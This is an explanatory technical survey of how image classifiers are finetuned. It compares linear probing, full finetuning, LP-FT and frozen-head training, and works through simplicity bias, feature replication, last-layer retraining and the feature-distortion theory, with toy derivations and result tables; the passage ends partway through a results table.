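# Finetuning All Layers or Freezing the Classifier Head: Effects on Pretrained Features and Reliance on Simple Ones

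## The backbone, the head and what counts as a simple feature

People usually build an image classifier by taking a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large dataset, and training it further on the smaller dataset they care about. This further training is called finetuning, and it requires choosing which parts of the network may change.

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, or backbone, is every layer before the last; it turns an input x into a list of m numbers g(x), the features. The head is the last linear layer, a table W of m × k weights that turns the features into one score, or logit, for each of k classes:

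f(x) = Wᵀg(x)

The model predicts the class with the highest logit. In a ResNet-18, a common small image network, the backbone outputs m = 512 features, so a head for ten classes has 5,120 weights, compared with millions in the backbone. Although the head is small, it determines how much each feature counts towards each class.

### Four ways to train the two parts

| Procedure | Backbone | Head | Where the head starts |
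|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing (LP) | Frozen | Trains | Random or zero weights |
| Full finetuning (FT) | Trains | Trains | Usually random or zero weights |
| LP-FT | Frozen at first, then trains | Trains in both stages | Random or zero weights for the probe; the probed head for the full finetuning |
| Fixed-head finetuning | Trains | Frozen | An already trained head, which stays as it is |

The definitions of LP, FT and LP-FT follow Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They recommend LP-FT because a random head causes large changes in the backbone early in training. These changes distort the features, which means the features change along some directions and not others. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) call fixed-head finetuning Fixed Linear FineTuning (FLFT) in *Learning an Invertible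 Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

The head's starting point matters when comparing papers. Addepalli and colleagues start both full and fixed-head finetuning from a head already retrained on a frozen backbone. Their full finetuning is therefore closer to the second stage of LP-FT than to full finetuning from a random head.

### Test data that differ from the training data

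In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same distribution as the finetuning data, P_id. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one, P_ood. Kumar and colleagues write the two errors of a classifier f as expected losses:

L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_id, and L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_ood

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus the average of ℓ. Accuracy can differ widely between datasets. A pretrained ResNet-50 finetuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 images but only 82% of images from STL, a different photograph collection.

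One common cause is a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell swans from bears using only white swans and black bears. Colour and shape each separate the two classes perfectly. A classifier that relies on colour alone fails if the test set contains black swans and polar bears, but nothing in the training data shows that colour is the wrong feature to use.

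Most benchmarks are less severe, because a few training examples break the correlation. In Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the background matches the bird in 4,555 of 4,795 training images. An average would hide failure on the 240 mismatched images, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background.

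### What makes a feature simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when complex ones predict the label as well or better. Testing for this bias requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero along some axis and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis (a "5-slab"), the boundary needs four.

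They then built datasets with 50 input coordinates, one of them linear and the other 49 independent 5-slabs, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. To see which coordinates a trained network relied on, they shuffled the values of some coordinates across examples, which destroys their link to the label, and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. The score fell to 0.5, which is chance, when they shuffled the linear coordinate, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 slab coordinates. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the slabs, since they did so and reached 100% accuracy once the linear coordinate was removed.

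The networks kept this preference even when it lowered accuracy on ordinary ID data. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and paired it with 7-slabs that predicted all of them. The networks still used only the noisy coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy.

In their theorem for networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, while the output weights keep their random initial signs. Training ends with a weight on the linear coordinate that is larger than the weight on a 3-slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. So the bias toward the linear coordinate can arise entirely below a frozen head, at least in a network that starts from random weights.

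Counting linear pieces works when each feature has its own coordinate, as it does in data built for the purpose. Photographs do not come apart like that. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, offer a definition that needs no list of features. A model f has the bias if there is a projection P of the input onto a few dimensions such that:

- P keeps far fewer dimensions than the input has;
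- swapping everything outside those dimensions for the corresponding part of another example leaves the output almost unchanged, so that f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁), where P⊥ keeps what P discards;
- a separate model, trained only on the discarded part P⊥x, still reaches high accuracy.

Without the last condition, the definition would also cover a model that discards only noise. Morwani and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer satisfy the definition on a broad family of datasets with one linearly separable coordinate. They also report the same low-dimensional dependence in networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small ImageNet subset. A drawback of the definition is that the projection may not correspond to anything a person would call colour or background.

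A third definition measures simplicity in bits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p costs L(p) bits to write down, plus D(p) extra bits for every label it predicts imperfectly, so with N training examples the total is

L(p) + N · D(p)

A simple rule is cheap to write down and a complex one is dear, but the fixed cost matters less as N grows. Setting the totals for a simple rule s and a more accurate complex rule c equal gives the dataset size at which the complex rule becomes the cheaper one:

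N* = (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c))

Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether the digit is smaller or greater than five. Digit shape is the reliable feature and colour the shortcut. They estimated L(p) from how many examples a network needs to learn the rule, so in practice a "simple" feature is one that a network learns from few examples. Then they trained networks on datasets of increasing size and noted when the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. They also tested a second kind of switch, using images with small watermarks that were more predictive than shape within the training data but hard to memorise and unreliable elsewhere. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks, so beyond a certain point more data made them less robust. Across the configurations for both kinds of switch,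 the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

When both rules predict perfectly, D(s) equals D(c) and the formula predicts no switch at any dataset size, which agrees with what Shah and colleagues saw with equally predictive features. Their noisy case is harder to explain, because the formula implies a switch at some dataset size, yet the networks had enough data to learn the slabs alone and did not switch. Perhaps N* was higher still, but neither set of experiments shows whether it was. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining lowers the penalty on complex rules and so moves the switch to smaller datasets. That would matter a lot for finetuning, but the networks in their experiments all started from random weights.

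Different definitions of simplicity can give different results, and a stronger bias towards simple features can sometimes help. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) measured how much more the logits of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images with captions, respond to coarse image content than to fine detail. Smoothing the activation functions of one finetuned CLIP model raised that ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure of simplicity barely changed. The models with the stronger bias did better on OOD tests but worse against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image meant to cause an error. A bias towards coarse content presumably helps when the shift leaves that content intact, but it would not help with the black swans.

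### Paired-image tests

Image experiments usually compromise by combining a simple feature and a complex one in the same image. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing zero with a car and one with a truck, so that either half was enough to give the label. After training, they shuffled one half across the test images and measured the accuracy. Four standard architectures relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%.

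Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, adapt the design to finetuning. Their "dominoes" pair each of the ten digits with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The photograph determines the label, and the digit matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. They report accuracy on test images that keep the pairing and on images with random digits. A model that scores high on the paired images and low on the random ones has relied on the digit. For an OOD test, they replace the CIFAR-10 photographs with photographs from STL-10.

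Addepalli and colleagues also use ten classes, but give each half its own ResNet-18 and join the two sets of 512 features just before the head. They can then remove one half by replacing its 512 features with their average over the whole dataset, which avoids showing the network a strange image. A network trained from scratch on the pairs scored 99.8% on intact pairs, 97.4% with the photograph's features averaged, and 51.9% with the digit's features averaged. Separate backbones make it easier to measure each half's effect cleanly, but the halves never compete for the same layers as they would in an ordinary network.

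The method used to remove half of an image can affect the result. If a black rectangle replaces the digit, the network may still be responding to the digit half. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a blank area resembles a one more than a zero, since a one has fewer white pixels.

### Features the backbone contains and features the head uses

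The 51.9% accuracy alone doesn't show whether the backbone learned little about the photographs or learned plenty that the head gives too little weight. One can test what the head uses by keeping it as trained and disturbing the input or the features. To find out what the backbone contains, one freezes it and trains a new head on data in which only the feature of interest predicts the label.

When Addepalli and colleagues trained a fresh head on pairs with shuffled digits, accuracy based on the photographs rose from 51.9% to 65.1%. A whole network they trained on such pairs from the start reached 88.5%. The head therefore accounted for about 13 points of the roughly 37-point shortfall, and the backbone for the other 23 or so. They attribute the head's share to feature replication, in which the network encodes a simple feature in many coordinates and a complex one in few.

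In other cases, the head is responsible for nearly all of the failure. Kirichenko and colleagues finetuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds after removing every image whose background didn't match the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they put the same birds on a plain grey background, the same model reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained only on grey backgrounds. The model could recognise the birds well, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted. The backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, so it probably learned some of what it encodes about birds before the finetuning.

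This does not always hold. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on two-class paired images and found that a fresh head could recover the complex half accurately when the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images. It could not when the agreement was perfect and the complex half was a photograph of a car or truck. A backbone trained only on the digits did about as well, with 61.4% accuracy where chance is 50%. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training learns the reliable feature only when that feature leaves much less of the label unexplained than the spurious one does. Otherwise, the trained features can serve a fresh head worse than the pretrained ones did. The data alone do not determine what a backbone learns. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds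 with a method meant to diversify their features, and could read much more about the photographs from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round ones.

The reverse mismatch can also occur, where a good head sits on a backbone that still contains the shortcut. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, studied a classifier for blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. Training that minimises the loss of the worst group gave 86.3% worst-group accuracy. When they froze that backbone and trained a new head on the original, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, hardly better than the 40.0% for a backbone from ordinary training. A separate probe could predict the person's sex from the features 92.5% of the time, though Deng and colleagues caution that this does not show the original head used that information. Le, Schlötterer and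 Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that even a head retrained on balanced data can improve worst-group accuracy and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

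## Why a trained head favours simple features

A head often makes poor use of the features its backbone provides. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with their feature replication hypothesis, in which simple features fill many of the backbone's output coordinates and complex ones fill only a few. A head trained in the ordinary way then spreads its weight across the coordinates, so the feature with the most copies gets most of the weight.

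### Counting colour and shape features

Their evidence comes from a small convolutional network with four layers, 32 features and a single output. They trained it on a version of Coloured MNIST in which handwritten 1s appear on reddish colours and 5s on greenish ones. The two colour ranges overlap slightly, and either digit is equally likely within the overlap, so colour predicts the label slightly less well than shape, which predicts it perfectly.

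Addepalli and colleagues counted a feature as a colour feature if its correlation with colour exceeded 90%, and applied the same rule to shape. Of the 32 features, 26 tracked colour and 4 tracked shape. Accuracy was 99.9% on ID images but 59.1% on OOD images, where the colours were random and guessing would give 50%.

If the training colours are spread evenly over their ranges, about 3% of the images fall in the overlap, and a classifier that used only colour would reach about 98% accuracy. The network did better than that, so it presumably also used shape when the colour was ambiguous.

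The count is a rough measure because coordinates with large values affect the output more than those with small values, and because the 90% cut-off is arbitrary. It also comes from one small network on one dataset. Still, the correlations among the 32 features formed blocks of near-duplicates, as expected if many of the features were copies.

### The maximum-margin head

To show why copies matter, Addepalli and colleagues use a toy problem with two equally good features. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and

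x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Either feature alone gives the label perfectly. The backbone outputs x₁ in d coordinates and x₂ in one:

g(x) = (x₁, …, x₁, x₂)

The maximum-margin head separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. Equivalently, it is the shortest weight vector w that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

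minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y · wᵀg(x) ≥ 1 for every example

The hardest examples are those where the noise pulls both features as close to zero as it can, so that y·x₁ = y·x₂ = 0.5. For them, the constraint requires half the sum of the weights to be at least 1, so the weights must add up to at least 2. Among all sets of d + 1 numbers with that sum, equal numbers have the smallest sum of squares. Each weight is therefore 2/(d + 1). Every other example lies further out on the correct side, so this head satisfies its constraint too. Adding up the copies gives

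total weight on x₁ = 2d/(d + 1), and total weight on x₂ = 2/(d + 1)

A trained head puts more weight on a feature that is copied across coordinates because the same total weight then adds less to the length of w. Putting a total weight a on one coordinate adds a² to the squared length of w, while spreading it evenly over d copies adds only a²/d.

With d = 5, each of the six weights is 1/3 and the score is (5x₁ + x₂)/3. The table shows what happens to a typical positive example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1, when one of its features shifts.

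| x₁ | x₂ | Score with one copy of x₁ | Score with five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/3 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −4/3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 4/3 |

A one-unit shift in x₁ moves the score by 5/3, compared with 1/3 for the same shift in x₂. If the two features indicate different classes, the head predicts the class indicated by x₁.

Suppose in the test data x₁ is centred on zero for both classes, with the same noise as before, while x₂ still predicts the label. The five-copy head misclassifies a positive example when 5n₁ + n₂ < −1, which happens 30% of the time. The one-copy head makes no errors. As d grows, the error rate approaches 50%, although x₂ alone still classifies every example correctly.

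The toy problem overstates the imbalance between features seen on Coloured MNIST. By the same formula, 26 copies of one feature and 4 of another would receive total weights in a ratio of 6.5 to 1. But on the test images, the colour features had an average correlation of 0.81 with the output and the shape features 0.61, a much smaller gap. One likely reason is that colour alone does not separate the training classes, so the head needs enough weight on shape to classify the ambiguous images correctly. The number of copies seems to predict which feature dominates better than it predicts how strongly that feature dominates.

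### Why gradient descent tends towards this head

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin solution when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, even though ordinary training doesn't explicitly require a wide margin.

Let u = y · wᵀg(x) be an example's score on the correct side. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), gets closer to zero as u grows but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing even after the head classifies every example correctly. For large u, the loss is close to e^(−u). The examples with the smallest u then supply almost all of the gradient, and each update adds multiples of those examples to w. Over time w becomes, in direction, a combination of the examples closest to the boundary, which is the form that the maximum-margin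 solution takes. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term eventually dominates, whatever weights the training started from.

The theorem fits linear probing best because it requires fixed features. It also depends on the optimiser and the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, has a different bias. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and to a large family of losses, but showed that it fails for losses that shrink too slowly as u grows.

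A more practical objection is that convergence is very slow. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that new heads trained on frozen features had not reached the maximum-margin direction even after ten times the usual number of steps, so heads trained in practice probably stop well short of it.

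In the toy problem, though, the bias appears at the first step. If the weights start at zero, the first update gives each coordinate a weight proportional to the average of y times that coordinate. This average is the same for all d + 1 coordinates, so x₁ gets d times the total weight of x₂.

If this account is right, training a new head on the same biased data should reproduce the bias. When Addepalli and colleagues did this with their pairs of digits and photographs, accuracy from the photographs alone rose by less than a point, to 52.7%.

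### Retraining the head on balanced data

Fitting the head to different data can produce a very different head. Kirichenko and colleagues turn the fresh-head test into a remedy called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). After ordinary training, they replace the head with one fitted to a small dataset in which all groups, such as water birds on land, are equally common.

The method takes its balanced data from the validation set, so it needs group labels only for that set. It keeps every example from the smallest group and samples the same number from each of the others. It then fits the head ten times on different samples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and averages the resulting weights.

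They compared it with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. CelebA is the blond-hair task described earlier, and the other two datasets contain text. In MultiNLI, where the task is to determine how two sentences relate, negation words are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are correlated with toxicity.

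| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new head gained between 9 and 41 points, roughly matching a method that retrains the whole model. But average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

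The backbones may differ less than these results suggest. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the heads of networks trained either ordinarily or with group DRO. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, but barely changed it for group DRO (90.6% to 90%). Across their datasets, none of the specialised methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after head retraining. This suggests that those methods mostly improve how the head weights the features, rather than the features themselves.

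### When a new head is not enough

Hill and colleagues later found that retraining the head gave significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Some researchers had reported gains from retraining the head without balancing the groups, which would be surprising if the head simply learns whatever bias its data contain. Hill and colleagues argue that these gains came largely from hidden balancing. For example, the Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than the training set.

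Balanced data help only if the head can separate the simple features from the reliable ones. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied small two-layer networks trained on strings of +1s and −1s. One function of the string determined the label, and a simpler function of other positions, the shortcut, agreed with the label most of the time. The hidden neurons split into two groups, one for each function. Retraining the head worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that tracked the shortcut. Those neurons kept tracking it even after the network had learned the reliable function well, so any later head could still use it. The network also learned the reliable function more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label.

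Features can be much less cleanly separated in larger image networks. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces the problem to average pooling. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of activations for each feature, and pooling reduces each grid to its average. In images that paired a digit with a photograph, a single position in a grid usually responded to one half of the image or the other, but averaging mixed the two responses. A new head can change the weight on each average but cannot separate the responses mixed in it.

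The researchers swapped each half of an image for the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. The photograph, which was the reliable half, accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ordinary training and 81.6% with a retrained head. This rose to 95.2% when they replaced the plain average over positions with a learned weighting and trained it together with the head. A network trained on data where the digit was never predictive reached 95.6%. Accuracy on mismatched images improved less, from 67.5% to 75.6% with a retrained head and 79.0% with the learned weighting added. The learned weighting gave no extra gain on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

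These networks started from random weights, which may have strongly affected the results. On Waterbirds, Chew and Wang's retrained heads reached only 73.3% accuracy on mismatched images, while the pretrained networks of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy. Network sizes and measures differ, so pretraining is not the only possible explanation for the gap, but Izmailov and colleagues also found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects how well a new head performs.

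Pretraining has its own biases, however. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. It chose the class matching the shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new head on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%, so retraining the head alone could not make up most of the difference.

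### When the backbone loses the complex feature

In a more extreme case, the backbone keeps so little of the complex feature that a better head has almost nothing to work with. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, describe how training might lead there. They study networks of the form

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ φ(vⱼ, x)

where vⱼ holds the input weights of hidden neuron j, uⱼ is its output weight, and φ is a smoothed version of the common ReLU activation. All weights start very small, and both layers train.

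Early in training, the neurons barely influence one another. Some align with a few directions that depend on the data but not on the number of neurons. These neurons grow much faster than the rest, so the network soon behaves like a much smaller one.

Tsoy and Konstantinov analyse the limit of training on a particular kind of dataset. The positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis and the negative examples around two opposite points on another, so no straight line separates the classes. In the limit, the share of the network's weights belonging to neurons that don't point towards any of the four clusters goes to zero. The proof assumes that a four-neuron version of the network converges to a certain balanced solution, an assumption they support with simulations and partial results.

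The theorem shows a network losing the variety of random directions present at the start, not learning shape and then losing it. To look for a similar effect in images, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of digits and photographs that always matched. At intervals they froze the backbone and trained a new head to recognise the photographs when the digits were random. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for the same training on photographs alone, and fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256.

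That drop occurred only when the new head was trained with a light penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy held steady, but the head needed weights about 50 times as large. So the backbone still held some information about the photographs, at a scale too small for an ordinary head to use. In the theoretical limit no head could recover that information, but in this experiment a head with large enough weights could.

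The apparent conflict with the success of DFR comes partly from differences in the data. The digits here matched the photographs perfectly, while Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the complex half well when the match was 95% or 99%. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that, given unlimited fresh examples, their networks eventually learned the reliable function even at 99% agreement. Tsoy and Konstantinov also assume that training starts from tiny random weights, so their analysis does not directly describe a pretrained backbone, which already has a wide range of features.

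### What each account predicts for a frozen head

If replication is the main problem, the effect of freezing the head depends on which head is frozen. A head trained in the ordinary way gives most of its weight to the simple feature, and freezing it preserves that allocation. In the toy problem with d = 5, the backbone could then reduce the influence of x₁ only by changing what some of the five copies encode. The training loss would drive little such change, since x₁ already predicts the training labels. A frozen head with a more even allocation should do better, because finetuning could improve the complex feature without shifting the head's weight back to the simple one. This is the reasoning behind the FRR penalty, which Addepalli and colleagues use to train such a head before freezing it.

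If the backbone has nearly lost the complex feature, the choice of head should matter much less. Even an evenly weighted head of ordinary size would pick up only a faint signal, so the backbone would have to strengthen or relearn the feature during finetuning. Doing so would barely reduce the training loss if the simple feature already fits the training data. Stopping the original training early, as Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest, may help more, before the other features become too small to use.

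Their theorem requires both layers to grow together, so it does not cover a frozen head. A neuron's input weights change at a rate proportional to its output weight, and its output weight grows with its input weights, so a small initial advantage grows. Fixing the output weights breaks this loop and might slow the loss of other features, but the theorem of Shah and colleagues shows that it would not remove the bias towards simple features altogether.

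## What full finetuning does to pretrained features

Most of the heads discussed so far used fixed features. Full finetuning changes the features along with the head, and can lose useful features that the backbone learned in pretraining. Kumar and colleagues argue that this distortion can hurt OOD accuracy because the head becomes suited to the features that changed and not to those that stayed the same. They prove this for a linear model and test the predictions on image classifiers. Later papers extend the argument to other models, and some dispute that it explains what happens in large ones.

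### A linear model with two layers

The model in the proofs predicts a number instead of a class:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x has d coordinates. The m × d matrix B represents the backbone and produces m features Bx, and the vector v is the head. The model is equivalent to a single weight vector w = Bᵀv, so it can only represent linear functions. Training it is still a nonlinear problem, because v and B are multiplied together.

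Let rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on training example i. The squared loss is L = Σ rᵢ², and its two gradients are

∇ᵥL = 2 Σ rᵢ Bxᵢ

∇_B L = 2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Full finetuning follows both gradients, while linear probing follows only the first and keeps B at its pretrained value B₀. The proofs use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The paper's abstract attributes high OOD error to starting from "a fixed or random head". "Fixed" describes the head's starting value, and training still updates the head.

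### Why the features change only in some directions

Take a direction u at right angles to every training input, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i. Multiplying the gradient for B by u gives

(∇_B L)u = 2 Σ rᵢ v (xᵢᵀu) = 0

So no update changes B along u, and Bu stays equal to B₀u however long training lasts. Inputs in the span S of the training data generally do get new features, and this uneven change is the distortion. The model's output along u can still change because the head changes, but the head is adapting to the new features of inputs in S, which u does not have.

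The argument depends on the first layer being linear. In a deep network, all inputs pass through the same nonlinear layers, so an update that fits the training images also changes the features of images unlike them. The theory therefore supports only the weaker prediction for real networks that OOD features change less than ID features.

### Why the head and the backbone move together

Under gradient flow, v and B change at rates given by the negative gradients. The product rule then gives the rate of change of vvᵀ:

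−2 Σ rᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + v xᵢᵀBᵀ)

Working out the rate of change of BBᵀ produces exactly the same expression. The difference between the two matrices is therefore constant:

vvᵀ − BBᵀ = v₀v₀ᵀ − B₀B₀ᵀ

This is the balancedness invariant. Adding up the diagonal entries on both sides shows that ‖v‖² − ‖B‖² is also constant, where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B. If the head grows, the backbone must grow too, and it can grow only in directions spanned by the training data.

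Because of the invariant, the layers' initial relative size also affects the rest of finetuning. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which derives exact training dynamics for two-layer linear networks, treats this balance as something that can be reset by rescaling the layers between pretraining and finetuning.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so y = x₁ + x₂. The model has one feature, and pretraining has found it perfectly. It is B₀ = (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction as the true weights. In training, x₂ is always zero, so a single example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1, is enough to represent the training data. The head is a single number that starts at 0.2.

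Linear probing only has to solve 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The model's weights are then 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1), which are correct on both axes even though the training data contained nothing about the second.

In full finetuning the first entry of B, call it b₁, changes as well, while the second stays at 0.707. The invariant becomes

v² − b₁² = 0.2² − 0.707² = 0.04 − 0.5 = −0.46

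Training stops when the model fits the data, which means vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v and multiplying by v² gives

v⁴ + 0.46v² − 1 = 0

The positive solution is v² = 0.796, so v = 0.892 and b₁ = 1.121. The final weights are (0.892 × 1.121, 0.892 × 0.707) = (1, 0.63). For the test input (0, 1), the model predicts 0.63 when the right answer is 1.

Full finetuning went wrong because b₁ rose and did part of the fitting. The head stopped growing at 0.892 and never reached the 1.414 that the unchanged second entry needs. The same calculation for other starting heads gives:

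| Starting head | Final head | Final b₁ | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.13 | (1, 0.62) |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.12 | (1, 0.63) |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 | (1, 0.80) |
| 1.414 | 1.41 | 0.71 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.52 | (1, 1.37) |

All five models fit the training data perfectly. Only the one that starts from the probed head, 1.414, is also right on the second axis, and a head that starts too large overshoots. (If the head were frozen at its starting value, b₁ would have to do all of the fitting.)

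### A lower bound on the OOD error

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues generalises the example to many features. It makes several assumptions:

- The true labels are exactly linear, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, with true weight vector w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆.
- The rows of B₀ and of B⋆ are orthonormal (at right angles to one another and of length one), and the pretrained features are within a distance ε of the true ones, after the best possible rotation.
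- The training inputs span fewer than d − m of the d input dimensions, so many directions never occur in training.
- The OOD inputs vary in every direction. Their second-moment matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] has a smallest singular value σ_min(Σ) above zero.

At every time t during full finetuning, the OOD error then satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · ( (c/√m) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε )

Here c is the cosine of the largest principal angle between the span of the pretrained features and the directions absent from training. Put differently, take any unit vector in the span of the features and keep only the part outside the training span; c is the shortest length that can remain. The theorem requires c to be positive. The other new quantity, φ, measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the true one:

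φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|

If the pretrained features are good and the starting head is poor, full finetuning has a positive OOD error at every point in training, so stopping early cannot remove it.

The proof shows that the model cannot have low error both on the training inputs and outside their span. The features never change outside the span, so low error there requires the head to come close to v⋆. Moving the head that far makes the backbone grow along the training inputs, and the model then gets those inputs wrong. In the example, v would have to reach 1.414 for the model to predict correctly along the second axis. The invariant would then make b₁ equal to 1.57, and the prediction for the training input would be 2.22 instead of 1.

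The example is slightly too small to meet the third assumption, but it still illustrates how tight the bound is. If the two test coordinates are independent with variance one, the lower bound on √L_ood is 0.24, and the actual value is 0.37. Since ε is subtracted, the bound would be negative, and so uninformative, if the pretrained features were off by more than 0.24. The bound's weakening as ε grows is an artefact of the proof, because worse features would not normally make finetuning safer. The theorem also guarantees error only in some directions outside the training span, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that it occurs in all of them.

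Two further theoretical results compare full finetuning with linear probing when the training data span more than m but fewer than d − m dimensions. As the pretrained features approach the true ones, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full finetuning. On ID data, full finetuning has the lower error whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can adjust them until the model fits the data exactly, which no head can do on the frozen features.

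### Starting from a probed head

Since the bound grows with φ, the natural remedy is to start from a better head, such as the one linear probing produces. Proposition 3.7 assumes perfect pretrained features and, again, mild conditions on the angles between the features and the training data. It shows that full finetuning has positive OOD error at all times if the head starts at random, but zero OOD error at all times if the head starts at the linear-probing solution.

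The second half follows because, with perfect features, the probed head already fits the training data exactly. Every rᵢ is therefore zero, as are both gradients, so the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing. The proof doesn't cover the case that matters in practice, where the features are imperfect and the second stage can change the model. Kumar and colleagues have no upper bound on the OOD error of LP-FT in that case, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

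### Accuracy under ten distribution shifts

Their main experiments finetune on six image datasets and test on ten OOD sets. On five of the six, they tried six learning rates for full finetuning, ran each three times, and chose the rate and the stopping point by ID validation accuracy. ImageNet was too large for this, so they ran three rates once each. The averages match the predicted trade-off, and LP-FT has the highest average accuracy both ID and OOD.

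| Average accuracy | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
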